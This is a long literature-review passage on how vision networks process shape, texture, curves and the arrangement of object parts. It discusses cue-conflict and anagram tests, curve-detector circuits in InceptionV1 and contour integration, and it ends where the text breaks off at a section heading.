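Silhouettes test whether a network can use an outline when no other cue is available. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tests whether networks rely more on shape or texture, using pictures in which the two indicate different classes. Style transfer creates these pictures by adjusting an image until the activity it produces in one layer of a network resembles that of the shape source, while the correlations between feature maps resemble those of the texture source. Given a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

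The full set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures in 16 classes. If a network gives the shape label for n_s of them and the texture label for n_t, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture 70 to 80% of the time. This finding made "texture bias" a standard description of convolutional networks.

The formula leaves out pictures for which the network gives neither label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of shape labels and 2% of texture labels right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Both score 80%, but the second recognises ten times as many shapes. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

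Measured shape bias also depends on which labels a network can choose from. When the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they gave the shape label for 4% of the pictures on average and the texture label for 21%. With the restricted list that researchers normally use, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and pictures.

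### How the choice of method produced the conflict

Other researchers had found that networks prefer shape. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023) reviewed the experiments and argued that much of the disagreement came from the methods.

For example, Ritter and colleagues (2017) tested an Inception network without using its class labels. They showed it an object, a second object with the same shape but a different colour, and a third with the same colour but a different shape. The network's final-layer activity for the first object was usually closer to its activity for the object with the same shape than for the one with the same colour. So the network could group objects by shape in this test and still classify them by texture.

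Whether a network appears sensitive to shape also depends on how the pictures are made. Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the background. When Tartaglini and colleagues compared networks' activity for such pictures, most networks grouped them by texture. When they masked the background so that only the object had texture, every network grouped them by shape. But an untrained ResNet with random weights also showed a strong shape bias in most of their conditions. Two pictures of the same shape in the same position share many pixels, and this alone can make a network's activity similar for both.

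Networks may also carry information about shape but give it little weight. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained probes to recover the shape and texture classes of cue-conflict pictures from the late layers of two networks. The probes recovered both classes with high accuracy, although accuracy for shape fell towards the output.

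Jarvers and Neumann therefore treat the methods as measuring different things. Silhouettes show what information a network can use, though they look unlike anything in its training. Cue-conflict pictures show which cue determines the network's classification, but they do not distinguish local contour from arrangement. Probes and comparisons of activity can be applied to the inner layers, where they can detect information that the network's choice of class does not reveal. A network may therefore pass one of these tests and fail another without inconsistency.

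### How training changes the preference

Geirhos and Michaelis also showed that a ResNet-50 does not have to prefer texture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in randomly chosen styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images learned to classify by shape.

Hermann and colleagues found that less artificial changes to the training pictures, such as distorting colours, adding noise and blurring, also reduced texture bias. Training on random crops increased it, probably because a crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. The design of the network mattered less. More accurate networks were generally less biased towards texture, but neither replacing convolution with attention nor using a layout modelled on the human visual system made a substantial difference.

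A network's preference also depends on how easily it can learn to predict the class from each cue. In an experiment that Jarvers and Neumann describe, Malhotra and colleagues added to each training photograph a single pixel whose colour indicated the class. The networks came to rely so heavily on this pixel that they did far worse on photographs without it. Networks therefore probably prefer texture in part because it predicts ImageNet's classes well and is easy to learn. With other kinds of experience they may learn more about shape. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) reports that the important part of its models' training was a varied series of views linked in time, like those a moving person or newborn chick would see.

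But a network can have a higher shape bias without having learned more about shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict pictures and retested 86 networks. The networks' shape bias rose consistently, although neither the networks nor the objects' outlines had changed. For ordinary networks, it rose as much as it does with training on stylised pictures. Doshi and colleagues also found that the regions that most influenced a ResNet-50 with stylised training were often still small patches rich in texture.

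### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the usual conclusion from the cue-conflict test. They object that its textures still contain colours and pieces of contour, and that texture fills the background as well as the object. They also point out that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

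Instead of making cues compete, they removed one at a time from 800 photographs in 16 classes. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and a greyscale version removed colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

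| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

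The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the photographs were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, not on texture.

That conclusion depends on comparing treatments of very different strength. On ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Even a network that relied equally on both would probably lose more from the shuffle. The shuffle also adds false edges along the cuts and breaks up any texture whose pattern is wider than a piece, about 37 pixels. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the treatments never remove a feature completely and can introduce artefacts.

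Comparing networks that received the same treatment is safer. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after modern training, up from 28%, so convolution itself does not cause the weakness. CLIP came very close to human performance.

When photographs were cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, people lost only 3.5% of their accuracy. A shuffled photograph of a dog still contains fur, colour and perhaps a whole face within one piece, so people can name the animal without seeing how its parts fit together. Staying accurate on shuffled photographs is therefore no evidence against sensitivity to arrangement, and the test cannot show which networks have it.

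### Shape and texture in recent networks

Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures to replace the cue-conflict set. Each new picture contains only one cue. The pictures fall into 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right label among all the network's answers. A right label counts as 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.01 in hundredth.

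For a basic ResNet-50, sensitivity to texture made up 49% of the total on the new pictures, while the network's texture preference on the old pictures was 77%. All three OpenCLIP models, which learned from captioned pictures, preferred shape on the new pictures, but only one clearly did on the old ones. Training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes greatly increased its shape preference on the old pictures but had no significant effect on the new ones.

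These pictures are much easier to recognise, and reporting each sensitivity separately is an improvement. But the shape classes and the texture classes contain different objects, so a network could score higher on shape because hourglasses are easier to recognise than corals. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it confirmed that training methods meant to encourage sensitivity to shape do so, which is disputed. They also count distinctive local structures as shape, so a network could score high without using the arrangement of parts.

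Researchers still use cue-conflict pictures. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary vision networks mostly followed texture on a small set of these pictures, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a convolutional network partly to imitate one that had learned from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and therefore mostly edges. Its shape bias moved close to that of people, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues describe this as a change in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture. The network's accuracy also fell faster than an ordinary network's as they cut pictures into smaller pieces and shuffled them. This is consistent with greater use of contours, but cutting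 pictures into small pieces breaks up both the contours and the arrangement of parts.

### When only the arrangement changes

A test of configural shape has to change the arrangement of an object's parts without changing the parts themselves. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped one half from left to right, and rejoined the halves so that the edges met. People recognised fewer of these "Frankenstein" animals than intact ones, but the networks did equally well on both. The networks included vision transformers and a ResNet trained on stylised pictures, which had increased its shape bias without making it sensitive to this change in arrangement.

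Jarvers and Neumann made similar silhouettes from 685 photographs, and versions with roughened edges. AlexNet and VGG-19 classified the plain and flipped silhouettes better than chance but not the roughened ones, as one would expect if they used only local contour. ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and a vision transformer were above chance on all three. These networks may combine contours over longer distances or use local pieces larger than the roughness. In either case, their above-chance accuracy on flipped silhouettes is no evidence that they need the correct arrangement.

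But silhouettes don't look like training photographs, and flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing. Doshi and colleagues avoided both problems with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures that arrange the same 16 square patches differently. In one pair, for instance, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced each pair by adjusting a single set of patches until each arrangement looked like the intended animal. The 72 pairs show nine kinds of animal.

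A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures:

Configural Shape Score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

A network that looked at each patch separately and ignored its position would give both pictures the same label. It could label half of the pictures correctly but would score zero, because both labels in a pair must be right. Guessing at random among the nine animals would score 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Suppressing texture cannot raise the score by itself, because both pictures contain the same texture.

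| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | not given | 16.67% | 12 |
| BagNets | Labelled pictures | 41% to 61% | 1.4% to 5.5% | 1 to 4 |

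The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same general design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs as the other. So neither attention nor accuracy on ordinary photographs is enough for a high score. The best of the 86 networks came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

BagNets serve as a control. Each of their units takes input from a region at most 33 pixels across, which is large enough to include the join between two patches but too small to include a whole animal. BagNets scored close to chance. This suggests that the joins don't reveal the answer. Doshi and colleagues also found that DINOv2's score fell sharply when they blocked attention between distant patches, which is further evidence that it combines information from across the picture.

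Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training, and training that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other (0.64² ≈ 0.41). A researcher who knows a network's shape bias therefore still knows fairly little about whether it can recognise an arrangement.

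The anagrams look like paintings, which networks trained on captioned pictures from the web have probably seen far more often than networks trained only on ImageNet. A low score could therefore come from difficulty with the style as well as from insensitivity to arrangement. Comparing how often a network recognises one picture of a pair with how often it recognises both would help to separate the two causes. The test is also small, with each pair worth 1.4 percentage points, but this hardly matters for the 39-pair gap between the two ViT-B/16 networks.

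### Which ability does each claim concern?

The findings that seemed to contradict one another are mostly about different abilities:

| Claim | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|
| Networks judge shapes as people do (Kubilius and colleagues) | Local contour, and possibly more |
| Networks have no access to global shape (Baker and colleagues) | Configural shape, in VGG-19, tested on silhouettes |
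| Networks are biased towards texture (Geirhos and Michaelis) | Preference when shape and texture conflict |
| Networks are not biased towards texture (Burgert and colleagues) | Loss of accuracy when local contour or texture is degraded |
| Some recent networks approach human performance (Doshi and colleagues) | Configural shape |

The claims about ResNet-50 in Burgert et al. and in Geirhos and Michaelis could both be right. The network could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need intact contours to recognise an ordinary photograph.

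Lyu and colleagues set out to explain how VGG-16 becomes so sensitive to object shape, but they did not say which of these abilities they meant. The closest evidence comes from VGG-19, which has the same design with three more layers. VGG-19 responds to local contour, and its results on silhouettes do not suggest that it needs the parts to be in the right places. An explanation of shape sensitivity in VGG-16 should therefore begin with how its units detect edges and curves. To learn how a network recognises the arrangement of parts, it makes more sense to study one that has been shown to do so, such as DINOv2.

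## How do networks detect curves and contours?

The tests on silhouettes suggested that networks respond to short pieces of contour, the line where an object meets its background. Researchers have explained this in two ways. Some measure which contours make a unit active and summarize the results in a formula, as neuroscientists do for cells in the brain. Others examine the weights to find the steps that turn edges into curves. Both kinds of study have used older convolutional networks and tested them with drawn shapes, so they are fairly easy to compare.

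### 362 shapes

V4 is an area of the primate visual system between the areas that respond to edges and those that respond to whole objects. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's boundary, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for units like these in AlexNet. They used 362 pictures of 51 simple closed shapes from an earlier experiment on monkeys, with each shape filled in white on black and shown at up to eight rotations.

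They then fitted a model to each unit's responses. Every point on a shape's boundary has a curvature c, which is negative for a dent and 1 for a sharp point, and an angle a around the shape's centre. The model gives each piece of boundary a score:

score = exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here μ_c and μ_a are the unit's preferred curvature and angle, and the two σ's set how quickly its response falls as curvature and angle move away from those values. The model predicts a strong response to any shape with a high-scoring piece.

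For unit 113 in the second layer, the best fit was a curvature of 1 at 135°, with a σ_a of 23°, so the unit seems to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. If the point moves 45° around the shape, the second factor drops from 1 to exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)), or about 0.15. The model's predictions correlated with the unit's responses at r = 0.78, so they account for about 61% of the variation. For a V4 neuron that preferred sharp points on the left, r was 0.76.

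The model does not fit arbitrary responses well. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, r was below 0.07 for 99% of units, whereas with the real responses it was above 0.07 for 99% of them. The fits were also weaker without training. In an AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had an r above 0.5, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network.

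V4 neurons also keep their shape preferences when the shapes move within their receptive fields, but unit 113 does not. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among them were almost unrelated to its preferences at the centre. Typical units matched V4 on this measure only in the last four of AlexNet's eight layers. The untrained network had the same convolution and pooling, but its units did much worse, so those steps alone do not make units tolerant of movement.

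### A good fit to the wrong feature

Pospisil and colleagues also looked at the photographs that most excited the best-fitting units, and projected the activity back through the connections to see which parts of each photograph had caused it. Unit 113 responded to lines at one orientation. The drawn shapes with a sharp point at the upper left also had long edges running up to the point, and the unit responded to these edges rather than to the point itself. The formula describes the unit's responses to the 362 shapes well but is misleading about what the unit detects.

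Units in the middle layers looked more like detectors of object boundaries. One in the fifth layer responded most to the upward points of objects, especially wolves' ears and steeples. Unit 3591, in the seventh layer, had nearly the same r as unit 113. It preferred starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears, and kept these preferences when the shapes moved. Units that do quite different things can therefore fit about equally well.

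Shape is also only part of what excites the deepest units. The ten best-fitting units in the final layer responded more than eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best drawn shape, while in layers two to four the ratio was about two. One of these ten is the output unit for "red wolf", which probably depends on fur and colour as well as pointed ears.

The formula's inputs are curvatures and angles that someone has already measured, whereas AlexNet's inputs are pixels. None of the formula's terms corresponds to a weight or an earlier unit, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard it redescribes the tuning without explaining it. Pospisil and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they note that nobody knows how the tuning arises in V4 either. They also found that single AlexNet units predicted the responses of V4 neurons about as well as the formula, which did better for 56 of 109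 neurons and worse for the other 53. Unlike the formula, these units have weights that we can examine.

### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI did examine the weights, though in a different network. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), they studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of Google's InceptionV1. They claimed that these units respond to curves and not to something that tends to accompany curves, respond to many kinds of curve, have no second function, and together cover every orientation.

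Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Cammarata and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, because everything in the image is there to raise the unit's activity. But Geirhos and colleagues showed that a visualisation can be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs.

Cammarata therefore sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one had activated unit 379. The images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve at the right orientation. But such images are rare, as the unit is active only about 11% of the time, and then usually weakly. If we weight each image by the activity it causes, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output.

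Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to mistakes in the sorting. As evidence, they visualised which units in the previous layer had contributed to the unexplained responses, and saw faint curves that the sorting had missed. This argument is partly circular because the visualisation shows whatever patterns the contributing units respond to most strongly, and many of those units are early curve detectors. It would show curves even if random noise had activated those units. So the claim that the unit has no second function is the least secure of the four.

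Drawn stimuli gave clearer results. Some simple curves excited a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the curve's colour made little difference. The units also responded to angles when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and they responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. They responded weakly to straight edges. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one unit, its activity gradually fell while the activity of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activity by several standard deviations.

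All of this is still stimulus-response analysis, though more thorough than fitting one formula to one set of shapes. Cammarata and colleagues use "causality" to describe what in a picture excites a unit, not how the unit produces its response or what the rest of the network does with it.

### From small curves to larger ones

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the weights produce a curve detector. Its main inputs come from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and each input connects to it through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If an earlier curve detector has the same orientation as the later detector, the positive weights in its grid form an arc in the shape of the curve the later detector responds to. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along that arc are negative. The later detector is therefore most active when small curves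 of the right orientation line up along a larger curve.

We can see why the negative weights matter in an invented example with three positions along an arc. At each position there is one early detector for curves that bend upwards and another for curves that bend downwards. Each gives 1 for its preferred curve and 0.4 for the opposite one. Let U be the sum of the three "up" detectors and D the sum of the three "down" detectors. We can compare a unit that uses both with a unit that ignores D:

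C = max(0, U − D − 1)

E = max(0, U − 1)

| Picture | U | D | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward arc | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Upward arc with one piece missing | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Downward arc | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Texture with curves both ways at every position | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Both units prefer the upward arc, but E also responds weakly to the downward arc, and it responds to the texture as strongly as to its preferred curve. The negative weights remove both errors. Something similar probably happens in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* reports that curve units in earlier layers respond weakly to curves of the opposite orientation, an effect it calls an echo, whereas those in mixed3b do not. If inhibition from opposite curves is the reason, setting the negative weights to zero should make echoes appear in mixed3b, which we could not predict from a tuning curve.

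The weights also have a symmetry that makes the account much shorter. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compare four curve detectors with orientations 90° apart. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so describing one detector also describes the others. The researchers chose these four because they were evenly spaced and had clean weights, and the other six may follow the pattern less neatly.

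In the next layer, the network combines curve detectors of different orientations into detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This helps confirm that the units detect curves, since inputs that responded to something else would be little help in detecting circles.

But the account leaves out many weights. The layer before mixed3b produces 256 maps, and a curve detector has 25 weights for each, or 6,400 in total. Olah and colleagues say in *Zoom In* that they do not understand the role of many of the smaller ones. Each may matter little, but together they could shift the unit's total input. The published grids also multiply two successive convolutions, which ignores a rectifier between them.

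### Weights written by hand

To test their account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote the weights of a small network that uses the same method to detect curves. They based these weights on their understanding of the method instead of copying the trained ones. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations with approximately the same activity as the trained units.

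This is unusually strong evidence that the explanation is detailed enough to implement. Someone who knew only that the units "respond to curves" could not have written the weights. The handwritten units are an approximation, though, and handle changes in colour and texture less well than the originals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also describes the weights as hand-tuned. If Cammarata and colleagues adjusted them until the responses looked right, the match is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been.

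A match on drawn curves also doesn't show that the later layers of InceptionV1 could use the artificial units. Neel Nanda notes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List* that the researchers also put these units into the original circuit and compared its performance, and he calls the work a gold standard for interpretability. Olah and colleagues claim only that the artificial units "significantly mimic" the originals, which is a weaker claim than that they fully restore the network's performance.

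A successful copy shows that the method Cammarata and colleagues read from the trained weights is enough to detect curves. They could easily have been wrong about this. The copy does not prove that the original network works in the same way, since many different networks could detect curves. The evidence that the original uses this method comes from its trained weights.

### How much of a mechanism is this?

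Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies a strategy for explaining mechanisms from fields such as biology and neuroscience to deep learning, with the curve circuit as a case study. In this strategy, researchers divide an ability into simpler operations, find the parts that perform them and, if they can, put the parts back together in a working model. Pospisil and colleagues located units with an interesting response but did not break that response down, while the OpenAI group completed all three steps.

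The circuit account therefore does much better than the APC formula on the mechanistic criteria of parts, operations and organisation. The early detectors are the parts, the weights show what the later unit does with their outputs, and the arc shows where each small curve has to be. The APC formula still usefully describes what such a mechanism has to produce. It also let Pospisil and colleagues compare thousands of units with real neurons, whereas the OpenAI group had to spend months on ten.

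The evidence from intervention is less complete. The handwritten units test the method, and one could test its details by editing individual weights, as Olah and colleagues recommend. But none of the seven arguments they list for curve detectors tests whether the network needs these units to recognise an object. The circle and spiral detectors in the next layer still respond to shapes much simpler than a whole object such as a teapot. Without a test of object recognition, the circuit explains only sensitivity to local contour, one of the abilities that people call sensitivity to shape.

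This account is also mainly about one network, InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues show similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that the same features and circuits form in different networks. VGG-16 has almost the same design as VGG-19, so it probably has curve detectors too. If so, the InceptionV1 circuit would be a good model for the explanation Lyu and colleagues wanted, but someone would still have to check that the weights in VGG-16 follow the same pattern.

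### Curves without a unit of their own

*Curve Detectors* notes two large gaps in the orientations that the ten curve detectors cover. "Double curve" units, which respond to two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors that don't correspond to any single unit. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which can find features that are combinations of units, on the activity of the network's early layers. Some of the resulting curve features matched known units, and others filled several gaps in the set of known detectors.

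One double curve unit split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error. When training required greater sparsity, that feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

This shows that the ten units are an incomplete list of the curve circuit's parts, but it does not refute the circuit. A researcher who switched off all ten would leave some curve detection intact, and might wrongly conclude that the network relies little on curves. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

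### Automatic discovery

Nobody could study every unit in a large network as closely as Cammarata and colleagues studied these ten. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a method that starts from a few example pictures of a concept. To measure the link between a unit and one in the next layer, the method multiplies the first unit's activity by how strongly the second changes with it, then averages the result over the pictures. In each layer, it keeps the units most strongly linked to those kept in neighbouring layers, and it repeats this step until the selection stops changing.

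The method used 100 pictures of cars to recover a whole circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. In this circuit, units for wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a car detector. The method also found other units that respond to cars.

As a causal test, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. When they cut the sports car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. This is the error one would expect if the circuit carried information about the sports car and nothing else.

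In the same experiment, cutting the units with the largest weights had no more effect than cutting units at random. A large weight contributes nothing if the unit behind it is inactive. The original car circuit came from looking at large weights, so this result is a reason for caution about the method behind the curve circuit. But the experiment covered only the last three layers of the network and concepts such as "tabby cat", and the case for the curve circuit rests on the spatial pattern of the weights as well as their size.

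The method can be useful without explaining how a circuit works. CLIP, the network trained on pictures paired with text, tends to give the wrong colour for a traffic light if that colour is written on the picture. Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit that responds to text and removed it without needing to know how it reads letters. Accuracy on such pictures rose from 3% to 87%.

More recent methods have the same limitation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searches a vision transformer for a set of connections sufficient to preserve its behaviour on a task such as classification. It patches activity between ordinary pictures and altered ones that lack the evidence of the object. Choosing connections instead of units shows more about how information travels, but someone still has to work out what happens at each step.

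### Curves in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to describing a circuit for contours in a transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, and people described about 6,600 of the features by hand. In the second layer of one network, they found curve features that each responded to a particular angle and together covered all angles. They also traced a circuit from line features to curve features, much like the one in InceptionV1.

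One feature in the transformer's first layer responded to an L-shaped corner when the corner fell within a single patch, but not when the edge of a patch cut through it. Convolutional networks mostly avoid this problem because their windows overlap, so a corner that straddles two windows usually falls inside a third.

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. For the transformer trained on labelled pictures, the selected features preserved an average of 94.1% of the target class's score across circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for random features. When the researchers switched off the circuit's features in one layer, activity in its later features fell by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. So the selected features affect one another, although the difference from random circuits is much smaller on this measure.

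These scores are for circuits that recognise whole classes, so they do not test the curve circuit separately. The method is also a problem for studying contours, because it keeps its circuits small by averaging each feature's activity over all the patches in a picture. Three small curves then give the same average whether they lie along one arc or in three separate corners. In InceptionV1, their positions distinguish a large curve from a jumble of small ones.

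### From the network back to V4

Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, combine the two approaches. They use AlexNet to generate hypotheses about how V4 neurons obtain information about the curvature and position of an object's parts. Earlier work had found that the third layer of such networks resembles V4 most closely. Chen et al. trace how units in this layer depend on the second layer, through the weights, rectifiers and pooling, and how the second layer depends on the edge filters in the first.

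One hypothesis is that V4 neurons responding to pieces of three-dimensional shape depend almost entirely on broad differences in brightness, because shading is a cue to depth. Neurons responding to two-dimensional shape should depend more on differences in colour. The experimenters can test this by measuring how sensitive both kinds of neuron are to colour, and to coarse and fine patterns. Their conference abstract describes the colour test but gives no results.

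## How do networks recognise the arrangement of an object's parts?

The curve circuit works within a small window of the picture. It can help a network find the point of an ear, but not determine whether the ear is on top of a head or under a belly. To recognise an arrangement, a network has to combine information from distant places in the picture before it loses the position of each part.

### Why a count of parts is not enough

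Take an invented strip with three places. Hᵢ is 1 if place i contains a head, and Tᵢ is 1 if it contains a tail. One kind of animal has its head just to the left of its tail, and the other has it just to the right. This sum detects the first kind:

u = max(0, H₁ + T₂ − 1) + max(0, H₂ + T₃ − 1)

| Picture | Heads in total | Tails in total | Head in the middle? | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, tail, blank | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
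| Blank, head, tail | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Tail, head, blank | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Blank, tail, head | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

The totals are the same for all four pictures, so a network that only counts parts cannot tell the two animals apart. The position of a single part isn't enough either, since both animals can have their head in the middle. The sum u gives the right answer every time because each of its terms requires a head and a tail in the correct relative positions.

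Two parts of an object may be a hundred pixels apart in a photograph. A convolutional network can combine information about them in a later unit whose receptive field covers both, and a transformer can link their patches directly by attention. A recurrent network feeds activity back into the same or earlier layers, so information can spread between neighbouring units over several rounds.

A network may have such a route without using it. The later units of ResNet-50 have windows large enough for a whole animal, yet the network recognised both pictures in only 12 of the 72 anagram pairs. Attention also needs the codes that mark each patch's position. Without them, a transformer would give the same answer for any order of its patches.

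### Is recurrence necessary?

Vision scientists have mostly expected recognition of how an object's parts are arranged to rely on recurrence. *Optimizing a recurrent neural architecture for contour detection produces a tilt illusion* (Linsley, Kim and Serre, 2019) describes a consensus that the brain depends on recurrence for contour integration, the joining of separate edges into one line. It also notes that the leading computer systems for finding contours did not use recurrence.

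Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether a network with no recurrence could do contour integration. Each display contained 256 small striped elements. In half of the displays, 12 elements lined up along a hidden path. In the matching displays, those 12 stayed in the same places but pointed in random directions, so the path could be detected only from the relation between elements. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of AlexNet to tell the two kinds of display apart, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

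AlexNet never exceeded 60% accuracy with random weights. Its best layer reached 68% after ordinary training on ImageNet and 94.3% after further training on the contour task. Later layers did much better than early ones. To check that the network was following the path, the researchers moved each element sideways off it by up to 8 pixels, about half an element's width. Accuracy fell almost to chance, even though neighbouring elements were still close together and pointed in similar directions. The researchers concluded that the gradual growth of receptive fields was critical to the network's success.

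This shows that a feedforward network can integrate contours, but it is weak evidence about how ordinary networks recognise objects, because the ImageNet version did poorly. A contour is also an easier case than an animal such as a wolf, whose ears and paws don't continue one another. Each element of a contour continues the one before it, so a network can build up the line from neighbouring pieces, as the curve circuit does.

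Networks may learn to recognise the arrangement of an object's parts through ordinary training if they see enough images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, by Lonnqvist and colleagues, tested whether models could recognise objects from fragments of their contours. Models began to approach human performance only with about 5 billion training images. Training models specifically to integrate contours also gave them a high shape bias.

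### Arrangements of letters

*Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) separated parts from arrangement more cleanly, using patterns of four handwritten letters. The classes differed only in their letters in one task and only in the layout of those letters in another. The networks had to match a rotated or shrunken pattern to one of four examples, all from classes they had not seen in training.

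Networks trained on enough classes did well on both tasks. When the researchers replaced the letters with new ones, accuracy on the layout task hardly changed, while accuracy on the letter task dropped sharply. So the networks had learned something about layout that did not depend on particular letters. Networks trained on patterns in which both cues identified the class later did much better with layout alone than with letters alone. Recurrent networks did not favour layout noticeably more than feedforward ones. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet favoured layout more than a ResNet did.

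The low anagram scores of convolutional networks therefore probably reflect what ImageNet training rewards rather than a limit of convolution. Results on faces also suggest this. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same layout, so a network trained to tell people apart would benefit from registering small differences in spacing. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained on faces, one of them a ResNet, detected changes in both the layout and the features of a face.

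To see where this sensitivity arises, Jang and colleagues collected the 20 patterns that excited each unit most. These patterns tended to share letters in early layers and a layout in later ones. This is stimulus-response evidence, so it shows at what depth units become selective for layout, but not what operation makes them selective.

### Blocking attention by distance

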